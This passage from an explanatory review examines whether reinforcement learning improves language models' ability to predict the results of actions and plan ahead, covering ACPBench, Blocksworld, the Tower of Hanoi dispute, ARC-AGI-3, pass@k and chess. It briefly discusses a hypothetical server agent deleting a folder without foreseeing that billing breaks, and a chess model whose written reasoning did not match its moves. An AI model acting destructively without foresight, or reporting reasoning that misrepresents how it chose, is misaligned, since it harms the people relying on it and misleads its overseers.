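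For an input $x$, part $i$ adds $\sigma_i (v_i \cdot x)\, u_i$ to the output. The input direction $v_i$ determines which inputs trigger the change, the output direction $u_i$ determines what the change is, and $\sigma_i$ determines how large it is.

Suppose a part has $v=(1,0)$, $u=(0,1)$ and $\sigma=2$. Given the input $(3,5)$, it doubles the first number, ignores the second, and adds $(0,6)$ to the output. Another part with the same $v$ and $\sigma$ but $u=(1,0)$ would add $(6,0)$, so two parts that read the same number can have unrelated effects on the output.

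Xu and colleagues found roughly this relation between prediction training and task training. They took the checkpoint that had received both and identified the 500 strongest directions of the prediction update in each matrix. They then deleted part of the update from the later task training and tested the agent again. Averaged over similar and unfamiliar tasks, the agent succeeded 84.4% of the time with nothing deleted and 32.7% of the time with the whole task update deleted.

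| What they kept of the task update | Sorted by output direction | Sorted by input direction |
|---|---|---|
| Only what lies within the 500 directions | 58.6% | 81.6% |
| Only what lies outside them | 88.3% | 83.6% |
| Only what lies within 500 random directions | 49.9% | 41.1% |

Removing the part of the task-training update that lay in the prediction update's output directions did not hurt performance, and keeping only that part worked slightly better than keeping the part in an equal number of random directions. By contrast, keeping only the part that lay in the prediction update's 500 input directions recovered nearly the full success rate, which random input directions did not. So both kinds of training respond to many of the same features of a situation but change different things in the network's output.

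The separation on the output side also appeared in the checkpoint that had received only task training, so the order of training doesn't explain it. When the researchers edited that checkpoint's update, the agent succeeded on 81.2% of tasks with the part outside the 500 output directions and on 51.7% with the part inside them.

If reward for finishing tasks improved a model in the same way as training it on prediction, the two updates should write to the same output directions. They mostly don't, which fits the entropy result. The updates are nearly orthogonal, but this doesn't show that anything actively makes them so, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to orthogonal. The small gap between 58.6% and 49.9% is also about what one would expect if the updates were only loosely related.

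The separation helps explain why later task training left most of the improvement in prediction intact, although Xu and colleagues caution that they have not established a causal link. It doesn't explain why task training alone made the starting model's predictions worse. Those predictions depend on the original weights, and the researchers did not test how the task update interacts with those weights.

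### Testing knowledge of actions exactly

Much of the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models uses mathematics problems rather than household tasks. To test whether that training improves next-state prediction, researchers need provably correct answers to questions about actions.

Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2024), in *ACPBench*, built such questions from 13 planning domains, one of which is ALFWorld. Each domain has a formal description in which a state $s$ is a set of facts. An action $a$ has preconditions, a set of facts it deletes and a set of facts it adds. The action is possible if all its preconditions are in $s$, and the next state is then

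$$t = \big(s \setminus \text{del}(a)\big) \cup \text{add}(a)$$

One domain has a ferry that can carry one car at a time. To unload a car, the car must be on the ferry and the ferry must be at the dock. Unloading deletes the fact that the car is on the ferry and adds the facts that the car is at the dock and the ferry is empty. All other facts stay the same.

The benchmark has seven kinds of question. Applicability questions are about which actions are possible in a state, and progression questions are about which facts hold after an action. Progression questions are therefore the most direct test of next-state prediction, with the rules given in the prompt. The other five kinds mostly require reasoning about several actions, for example to determine whether a sequence of actions reaches a goal.

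In 2024 Kokel and colleagues compared ordinary language models with o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. These are the scores on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give 25%.

| Question | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this action possible now? (applicability) | 86.9% | 89.2% | 95.4% |
| What holds after this action? (progression) | 93.9% | 90.0% | 96.2% |
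| Can this fact ever become true? | 80.8% | 76.9% | 86.2% |
| Can this action ever become possible? | 65.0% | 52.5% | 85.0% |
| Does this sequence of actions reach the goal? | 62.9% | 53.9% | 63.1% |
| Is this step of the plan necessary? | 86.9% | 80.8% | 89.2% |
| Must this fact become true on the way to the goal? | 65.4% | 79.2% | 96.2% |

o1-preview answered three more of the 130 progression questions correctly than Llama did. Ordinary models could already predict the effect of one action well when given the rules. o1-preview's largest gains were on questions about what later actions could make possible or would require, though it did no better than Llama at checking whole sequences of actions. On yes-or-no versions of the questions, it did not consistently beat the best ordinary model.

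Even these gains are weak evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning. Kokel and colleagues call the comparison uneven. They limited the ordinary models to 1,024 tokens per answer, but not o1-preview, which generated about 5,700 tokens per multiple-choice question and cost roughly 20 times as much as GPT-4o. o1-preview also differed from the other models in ways that OpenAI had not published. All three models are now two years old, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

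Kokel and colleagues used supervised training to fine-tune Granite, a small IBM model, on questions from eight of the domains. On the other five, its score on multiple-choice progression questions rose from 28% to 82%. Worked examples can therefore teach a model something general about how actions change states, without any reinforcement learning.

### Does reinforcement learning on mathematics transfer?

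Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model that had only been pretrained, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by GRPO, with a reward only for correct answers. Two others learned by supervised fine-tuning to imitate correct solutions from a larger model, one using solutions written in that model's thinking mode and the other using solutions written in its non-thinking mode. The researchers then tested all the copies on other subjects, including agent planning, for which they used the multiple-choice part of ACPBench.

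| Training on mathematics | AIME 2024 | ACPBench | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 10.7% | 29.7% |
| Imitation, thinking mode | 52.0% | 68.6% | 21.9% |
| Imitation, non-thinking mode | 16.0% | 69.3% | 23.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 55.7% | 65.4% | 40.6% |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the model's ACPBench score by almost 55 points, but this gain probably overstates how much the model learned about actions. The starting score was 10.7%, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the starting model probably often failed to give an answer in the expected form.

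The copy that imitated non-thinking solutions supports this explanation. It gained only 3 points on AIME, so it had learned little new mathematics, yet it had the highest ACPBench score. Kokel and colleagues saw something similar with the untuned Granite model. Adding two worked examples and a request to reason step by step raised its average on multiple-choice questions in the five held-out domains from 17% to 31%. Most of the 55 points may therefore reflect learning to answer a question properly, which any of the training methods would teach.

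The ACPBench result strongly affects the evidence for Huan and colleagues' broader claim that reinforcement learning transfers well. Their transferability index divides a model's average relative gain on other tests by its average relative gain on mathematics. For other kinds of reasoning, the reinforcement-learning copy has an index of about 80%, but this falls to about 15% without ACPBench. Its relative gain on ACPBench was 511%, because the starting score was so low, compared with 37% on programming, 35% on graduate-level science questions and 7% on medical examinations.

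There may still be some real transfer to reasoning about actions, but the copy trained with reinforcement learning scored 3 to 4 points below both imitation copies. Huan and colleagues also report only an average across ACPBench's question types, so a gain in ruling out impossible plans would look the same as a gain in predicting what one action changes.

Reinforcement learning also changed the model less than imitation did. The researchers compared each copy's token probabilities with the starting model's using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. On prompts that tested instruction-following, the divergence was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after imitation of non-thinking solutions. Reinforcement learning had this small effect even though the researchers had switched off GRPO's penalty for diverging from the original model. If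 the same holds for questions about actions, training on mathematics probably leaves a model's knowledge of how environments behave roughly as it was after pretraining.

### Predicting what a program will do

For an agent that works on a computer, much of next-state prediction is predicting what a program will do. A shell command is a short program whose output appears in the terminal. Researchers can check such predictions exactly by running the program.

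Li and colleagues describe one system built to predict what programs do, the Code World Model. Its developers ran Python programs, recorded what happened at each step, and trained a model on the records. Given a program and its inputs, the model generates what the program prints, what it returns and how it ends. Because the model was trained directly on records of program behavior, its ability is not evidence that rewarding correct final answers would teach the same thing.

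The programming scores from Huan and colleagues are indirect evidence on this question, because a model has to anticipate to some extent what code will do in order to write a program that passes its tests. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the programming score from 29.7% to 40.6%, while both imitation copies scored lower than the starting model. This is stronger evidence of transfer than the ACPBench result, because the imitation copies had also learned to answer questions but did not improve at programming.

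Still, a programmer can write a familiar loop correctly without tracing what happens on each pass, and a model might do the same. A direct test would ask a model to predict the exact output of unfamiliar programs, both before and after reinforcement learning. It should include programs with side effects, such as one that deletes a file another program reads, because the printed output may not reveal them.

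### Why 99% accuracy is not enough

Models can become very accurate at predicting a single step when developers train them for it. Li and colleagues cite a study that covered five text environments and used 40,000 to 70,000 recorded episodes from each. Its models predicted the next state with about 99% accuracy in structured games such as ALFWorld.

If each prediction is 99% accurate, errors are independent and nothing corrects them, a chain of 100 predictions goes wrong about 63% of the time, because $0.99^{100}$ is about 0.37.

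The same arithmetic gives the number of steps $H$ that a model with accuracy $p$ per step can complete with a target chance of success $s$. Solving $p^H = s$ for $H$ gives

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

With a target success rate of 50%, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time can complete about 14 steps. At 99% accuracy it can complete about 69, and at 99.9% about 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that small gains in accuracy matter more than they seem to. Going from 99% to 99.9% hardly changes the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the chain of steps a model can complete about ten times as long.

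The formula rests on assumptions similar to LeCun's in 2023, and when they fail, its result can be too high or too low. A mistaken prediction about the contents of a drawer does no harm if the agent never needs the drawer. But a model's errors may concentrate in unusual transitions, which are often the ones that matter. An agent that can check the result of each action doesn't need a chain of 100 predictions, because each real observation replaces a predicted one. It needs a long chain when it has to judge a distant result before it acts, as with the billing folder.

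### Long chains with and without thinking

Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out a long series of easy steps. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn they supplied one or more words, and the model had to look up their values and add them to a running total.

The researchers designed this test to measure execution, the ability to carry out a plan that someone else has supplied. But the task is also a chain of transitions. The running total is the state, the word is the action, and the next state is the old total plus the word's value. Because the prompt contains the complete transition rule, a model can't fail from not knowing what the actions do, so the test isolates its ability to chain transitions.

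Models did badly when they answered without thinking. With one word per turn, all but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. A constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would produce the same result. Qwen3-32B was clearly more accurate than that on the first turn, so its accuracy must have fallen in later turns.

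The decline came partly from the growing length of the text and partly from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. They scored each new turn by whether the model correctly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The more errors the earlier answers contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect when the earlier answers were all correct, became less accurate when many were wrong.

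Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Pretraining teaches a model to continue a text with whatever fits it best, which after a string of wrong sums may be another wrong sum. They also found the effect in agents playing ALFWorld. If it applies to lookahead, the independence assumption would overestimate accuracy, because one bad prediction makes the next one more likely to be bad.

The effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models used thinking, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning might be responsible, because it trains a model to succeed at the task rather than merely continue the text. They also offer a simpler explanation, that the old mistakes had less influence because the thinking models did not refer back to their earlier answers and the record no longer included their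 earlier thoughts.

When the researchers asked models without this training to write a chain of thought, self-conditioning persisted, which suggests that reinforcement learning adds something beyond the extra text. But removing earlier turns from the record reduced self-conditioning even in models that wrote no chain of thought. A developer could therefore get part of the benefit without training, by changing the model's input.

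The largest differences appeared when models had to process many words in one turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not add up more than six. DeepSeek-R1 could add up more than 100. Among the leading models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If the formula above holds, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 9,750 steps.

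The comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 comes closest to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek built both from the same pretrained network. But R1 wrote out its reasoning, while V3 had to answer immediately. Much of the difference may come from writing down intermediate totals, which also helps models that are only prompted to reason. Sinha and colleagues report that it helps models trained by reinforcement learning more, but those models differ in other ways too.

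Adding numbers is also an easy case, since a model can break a long sum into parts and work on them in any order. Predictions about an environment often have to be made in sequence, because the effect of each action depends on the state left by the previous one. The prompt also contained every value in the sums, whereas an agent on a server may never have seen a file that affects the outcome.

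## Planning many steps ahead in puzzles and games

In a planning puzzle, the solver gets a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, and must find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Each action must be possible in the state produced by the earlier ones. A solver that mispredicts the effect of one action will therefore usually write an invalid plan, and a simple program can catch the mistake by carrying out the plan.

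A valid plan is only indirect evidence of foresight, because the program checks the plan and not how the model found it. The same puzzle and its solution may have been in the model's pretraining data, or the model may have learned a procedure that solves every puzzle of that type. Failures are also ambiguous, because a model can correctly predict the effect of every action but reach its output limit before it finishes writing the plan.

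### A Blocksworld problem and its renamed version

The most common test is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) lists the hand's four actions: picking a block up from the table, putting it down there, stacking it on another block and unstacking it. The hand holds one block at a time and can't take a block that has another on top.

This small problem is adapted from an example in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026). Block A is on B, B is on C, and C is on the table. Block D stands alone. The goal is to have C on A and B on D.

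| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack A from B | The hand holds A, and nothing is on B |
| 2 | Put A down | A is on the table, and the hand is empty |
| 3 | Unstack B from C | The hand holds B, and nothing is on C |
| 4 | Stack B on D | B is on D, and the hand is empty |
| 5 | Pick up C | The hand holds C |
| 6 | Stack C on A | C is on A, and both goals hold |

At step 2 the hand could legally put A on D instead, but step 4 would then be impossible until the hand moved A off D. The plan would grow to at least eight actions. A solver that looks ahead from step 2 to step 4 can avoid this detour.

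A solver can also do without lookahead by putting every block on the table and then building the goal stacks from the bottom up. This always works, though in this example it takes eight actions instead of six. The solver still has to track where the blocks are, but it never has to compare possible futures.

Researchers rename the problem to find out how much a model depends on having read about blocks. *AlgoPilot* (2026) describes a version called Mystery Blocksworld, in which the actions have names such as "attack", "succumb" and "overcome". *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) uses meaningless labels, so that "stack" becomes act3 and "on" becomes pred7. If we make up similar labels for the other facts, the rule behind step 6 might be that act3 applied to C and A requires pred2 of C and pred5 of A, removes both of these facts, and adds pred7 of C and A, pred5 of C, and pred1.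 A reader can work out that pred2 means being held and pred5 means having nothing on top, but the labels give no hint of this.

*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) points out that the renamed problem has the same transitions as the original. A program that searches through states would perform identically on both. If a language model does worse on the renamed problem, the familiar words were helping it on the original.

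Using meaningful names to plan can be legitimate. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) keeps them because replacing them would test symbol manipulation rather than planning in natural language. An agent on a real server would be right to treat a folder named "invoice_templates" with some care. A drop in performance after renaming therefore measures how much a model relies on words, but a model that relies on them may still foresee many consequences of its actions in familiar settings.

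### From o1 to models that rival classical planners

PlanBench, a set of planning tests from 2022, made this comparison standard. Its developers later used it to test o1-preview, OpenAI's early reasoning model, in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024). They gave the model 600 problems with three to five blocks, which needed plans of 2 to 16 steps, and then some harder ones.

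| Problems | Best ordinary model | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Blocksworld | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4.3% | 52.8% |
| Names replaced by random strings | 0% | 37.3% |
| Plain, with 6 to 20 blocks and at least 20 steps | Not reported | 23.6% |

Confusion about vocabulary is unlikely to be the only reason ordinary models do so much worse on Mystery Blocksworld. Valmeekam and colleagues included a translation back into the language of blocks, so that a model could translate the problem and solve the familiar version. GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the problems, compared with about 35% of the plain ones.

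o1-preview did far better, but its success fell off quickly on longer plans, and faster than compounding errors would explain. Even if the short plans averaged only four steps, a constant error rate per step would have left it with about 80% success at forty steps. Larger problems also have more blocks to keep track of. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected another cause too, that OpenAI had limited how many reasoning tokens the model could use.

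They also made 100 problems impossible by adding a contradictory condition to the goal. o1-preview recognized 27 of them as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. Correctly simulating any of those plans to the end would have shown that it did not meet the goal. o1-preview cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with $0.65 for GPT-4o. Fast Downward, a classical planning program that searches systematically through states, solved every solvable problem in about a quarter of a second each.

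By 2026 the results had changed a lot. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some Blocksworld tasks have as many as 477 blocks and plans of over 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. The current version of the paper includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026.

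| Solver | Plain tasks solved (of 360) | Renamed tasks solved (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

The classical planners had 30 minutes per task on a single processor, so the comparison does not account for the far greater computing power needed to run the language models. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 tasks in which every name was a random string. A model could hardly do this without working out the actions' effects from the stated rules and keeping track of them. Several of the models' valid plans were longer than 200 steps.

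Memory could still have helped, because the reasoning text that Google shows for Gemini often identified the original puzzle behind a renamed task from its structure alone. This happened consistently in four domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, and never in the other four. Adding up the results by domain, renaming reduced the number of solved tasks from 104 to 97 in the domains the model recognized and from 141 to 134 in the domains it did not. If the model had relied mainly on recognition, it should have lost many more tasks in the second group.

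The reasoning also shows that long plans don't always involve much lookahead. In Blocksworld, Gemini often followed a recipe that starts by putting everything on the table. Corrêa and colleagues found that the models did best in domains where the same pattern of actions repeats. In Sokoban, where one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 plain tasks, compared with 22 for Scorpion Maidu.

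Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's large improvement over GPT-4.1 probably comes from its training for reasoning. That is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports that reasoning models consistently beat ordinary ones on plain and renamed Blocksworld. One of them, QwQ-32B, typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a renamed problem. Models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output did particularly badly on the renamed version, which might mean they had copied the style of the reasoning without the skill. None of these comparisons is of the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

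### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument that reasoning models can't plan far ahead comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by researchers at Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It tested models on four puzzles that could be made larger step by step. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023.

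"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, for example DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks. As puzzles approached this size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm didn't help.

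*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, objected that a model may be able to solve the puzzle but stop short of writing out thousands of moves. Some outputs ended early with a remark about keeping the answer from getting too long. When asked instead for a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

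The actual output limit can't explain the collapse at 8 disks. By Lawsen's own figures, each move takes about 10 tokens, so the final list takes around 2,550, and the models had 64,000. The limit would begin to matter at 12 or 13 disks. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks and pointed out that the first illegal move usually comes early, around move 40 of 255 with 8 disks. A model that was only cutting its answer short would stop writing rather than make an illegal move.

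The short program shows that a model knows the textbook solution, but not that it can keep track of where the disks are. That ability hardly matters for the Tower of Hanoi, because an agent can write the program and run it. It matters more for the agent on the server, which has no program that simulates the company's billing system.

Small, steady errors may also explain the apparently sudden collapse. If a model makes each move correctly with probability $p$, it solves the $n$-disk puzzle with probability $p^{2^n-1}$, and adding one disk roughly squares that probability. DeepSeek-R1 solved the 8-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time, which corresponds to about 99.3% accuracy per move. The same accuracy would give 43% success with 7 disks and 3% with 9, so the steep drop doesn't require a special threshold. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. It tested models on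 a version of the puzzle with shuffled disk labels and the algorithm in the prompt, and their accuracy fitted a curve for accumulating random errors.

Shojaee and colleagues give two pieces of evidence against such a simple explanation. First, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. A constant error rate would not make the first mistake come earlier. Second, turning off random sampling in DeepSeek-R1 did not prevent the collapse. This second piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that always picks its most probable token can still pick a wrong one.

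Two groups then reduced the number of moves a model had to chain together. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at around 8 disks. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, let models make one move at a time and showed them the resulting position, so they never had to work out the current position themselves. The models still did worse than when they wrote out the whole solution at once. They got stuck in loops, repeating moves that had already failed to make progress.

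The looping suggests that the models chose moves poorly rather than lost track of the disks. But Su and colleagues ran each model only once, and the models that played move by move were ordinary versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1. Their result is therefore weak evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning.

The other disputed puzzle was River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. Lawsen pointed out that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the models had received zeros for unsolvable cases. Shojaee and colleagues withdrew those cases, but replied that models mostly failed with three or more pairs, even though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves.

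Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the river-crossing puzzle using only solvable versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across with a boat for four, in up to 200 moves, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, even though those solutions are shorter. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* likewise warns that long plans can repeat a simple pattern while short ones involve goals that interfere with each other. The length of a model's longest plan is therefore a poor measure of how far ahead it can see.

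The models in this dispute date from 2025 or earlier, but *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the sharp drop for the Tower of Hanoi, in a set of tests that included GPT-5 Pro. The puzzle is also unusually strict, because one illegal move ruins the whole solution. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) acknowledges the objection that a few mistakes are acceptable in many real tasks.

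### ARC-AGI-3, where the agent must discover the rules

In the puzzles above, the prompt states what each action does. ARC-AGI-3 instead puts an agent into small games it has never seen, without telling it the rules or the goal, and the agent has to find out both by acting. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a preview version in which each game had eight to ten levels and every new level introduced new mechanics.

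*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the full benchmark, which it describes as a test of exploration, modeling the environment, inferring the goal and planning. People can solve all of the games. The score compares the number of actions an agent uses with the number people use, so an agent that tries actions at random scores badly even if it eventually wins.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported the scores below in an April 2026 revision of that paper, in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

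| Tested | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at release | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that passes observations to the model and carries out its actions. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, so the foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models' scores. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for managing the context, which is the information still available to the model as the record of a game grows.

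These scores are better evidence of foresight than PlanBench scores, because no one tells the agent what its actions do. To play with few wasted actions, it has to learn this from a handful of observations and apply it to situations it hasn't met. Reciting familiar plans would help little. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months is hard to explain if language models can't do this at all.

But the score also depends on exploring well, guessing the goal and remembering what has happened, so it doesn't measure prediction alone. The gap between the two GPT-6 Astra scores shows how much memory can matter. The model was the same in both runs, so the extra 37 points came from the software around it, probably from a better record of earlier moves, which an agent needs in order to use what it learned from them.

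The scores also can't be used to determine what produced the improvement. The models differ in more than one way, including their training, and developers could have trained on similar games after March. According to the paper, earlier ARC tests became vulnerable as training data expanded to target them. A more direct test would be to stop the agent partway through a game and ask it to predict the result of an action it has not yet tried, using the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

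### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Some researchers think that reinforcement learning gives a model no new abilities and only makes it use old ones more reliably. They usually measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model makes $n$ attempts and $c$ of them succeed, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

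The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain no success. If one of ten attempts succeeds, pass@1 is 0.1. Of the 252 ways to pick five of the ten attempts, 126 leave out the successful one, so pass@5 is 0.5.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@k. For example, a starting model might solve each of ten problems in 10% of its attempts. After training, it always solves six of them and never solves the other four, so its pass@1 has risen from 0.1 to 0.6. But with 64 attempts per problem, the starting model would solve practically all ten, while the trained model would still solve six.

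*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that trained models outperformed their starting models when given few attempts, but did worse when given many. This held across several families of models and tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The starting models could already produce the solutions that the trained models wrote. On this view, training makes a model more likely to write good solutions that it could already produce.

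Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, observed the decline while training small models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Accuracy on single attempts kept rising, but after about 300 updates pass@256 fell below that of the starting model. They attribute this partly to the model learning only from its own answers, which means it learns nothing from problems it never solves. They also found that updates on problems it often solves make correct solutions to other problems less likely. When they concentrated training on problems the model rarely solves, pass@k improved.

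These numbers are an imperfect test of whether the starting model could really solve a problem, because some answers can be guessed. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the correct answer about 23% of the time. A long plan is much harder to guess. Shojaee and colleagues found that ordinary models matched the reasoning models on one set of mathematics problems when given the same total number of tokens, but the reasoning models kept their advantage on medium-sized puzzles.

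In other experiments, the trained model solves some problems that the starting model does not. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write program specifications, partly as conditions that must hold after a program has run, which is close to next-state prediction. With 256 attempts, the model solved 96.3% of the test problems after reinforcement learning, up from 85.7% before it. It solved 33 problems only after the training and one only before it. The paper also cites an earlier finding that prolonged reinforcement learning most expands the range of problems a model can solve where the starting model is weak. This might explain why the effect is smallest in mathematics, which models practice so much during pretraining.

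*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right after it. Even before training, the model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. Longer training added a modest improvement in reasoning to a much larger improvement from learning the answer format.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as new. In *Composition-RL* (2026), reinforcement learning on problems made by joining two others also helped models solve problems made from three. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 69% on these, compared with 40% after training on single problems. *Select and Improve* (2026) first taught models to reason either forward or backward on problems of two to five steps. Reinforcement learning then extended much of this skill to problems of six to nine steps, but a model that had learned only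 one direction never learned the other.

Being able to chain together more familiar steps improves foresight. The agent on the server may know that programs read templates from folders and that a program stops when its templates are missing, yet fail to combine these facts before deleting anything. Reliability also matters, because the agent has only one chance to foresee the billing failure before it deletes the folder. A starting model that foresees the failure in one attempt out of 64 has a good pass@64 score but would usually miss it.

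Whether reward produces such gains depends on how much the model benefits from getting the intermediate steps right. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) prove in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* that a model can learn a multi-step problem efficiently from rewards for the final answer if correct intermediate steps give it a clear advantage. Without that advantage, training may settle on a worse way of combining the steps. In some cases, the starting model determines which outcome occurs.

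### Teaching language models chess

Chess is a natural test of whether reward can produce foresight, since how good a move is depends on what can follow it. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained three small open models with GRPO on about 19,000 positions from chess puzzles. The prompt gave the position and the legal moves, and the model reasoned before choosing a move.

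Three language models were trained on chess with two different rewards. The first reward was 1 for the best move and 0 for any other, and two of the three models learned essentially nothing from it. The second came from a separate chess network, which estimated the chance of winning after each move. This estimate already took later consequences into account, so moves that helped only in the short term would not earn a high reward. The models did learn from the second reward, but they stopped improving when they could solve 25% to 30% of test puzzles. Chess models rated 1800, a strong club level for a person, solve about 66%.

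To find out why, Hwang and colleagues tested the models as they were before the training. They gave each one a position and one to five legal moves and asked for the resulting position. All six versions scored 0.0%. When the models had to pick the better of two moves, none did much better than chance. Training two of the models on 1,000 examples of expert-like reasoning by OpenAI's o3 before the reinforcement learning didn't raise the limit on their performance either. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the models had not learned enough chess in pretraining, and that reward alone may be unable to make up for it.

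The diagnosis fits the idea that training with reward relies on abilities a model already has, but the test was strict. The models had to write the whole board in a compact notation where a single wrong character made the answer wrong, so a model that understood most of the position would also have scored zero. Hwang and colleagues did not repeat the test after training, so their results can't show whether the reward improved the models' predictions. The Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues studied learned to plan from reward alone, but under much more favorable conditions.

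A later study shows that the results of reinforcement learning depend on what the model was trained on first. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on different kinds of chess data and then applied reinforcement learning. Their final model beat the leading open reasoning models at chess. Training the model first to name the best move gave the strongest play, but during reinforcement learning its written reasoning became inconsistent with the moves it chose, so the written reasoning was not what made the moves good. Training it first on sequences of several moves gave comparable play, and its reasoning continued to match its moves.

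## Whether agents choose by predicted consequences

Good predictions do not help an agent that ignores them when it acts. The reasoning a model writes before acting is also an unreliable sign of how it chose. One of Dionisopoulos and colleagues' chess models played well even though its written reasoning was inconsistent with its moves. Better evidence comes from experiments that change only how an agent chooses or what it can find out about the future.

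### The argument that step-by-step reasoning is short-sighted

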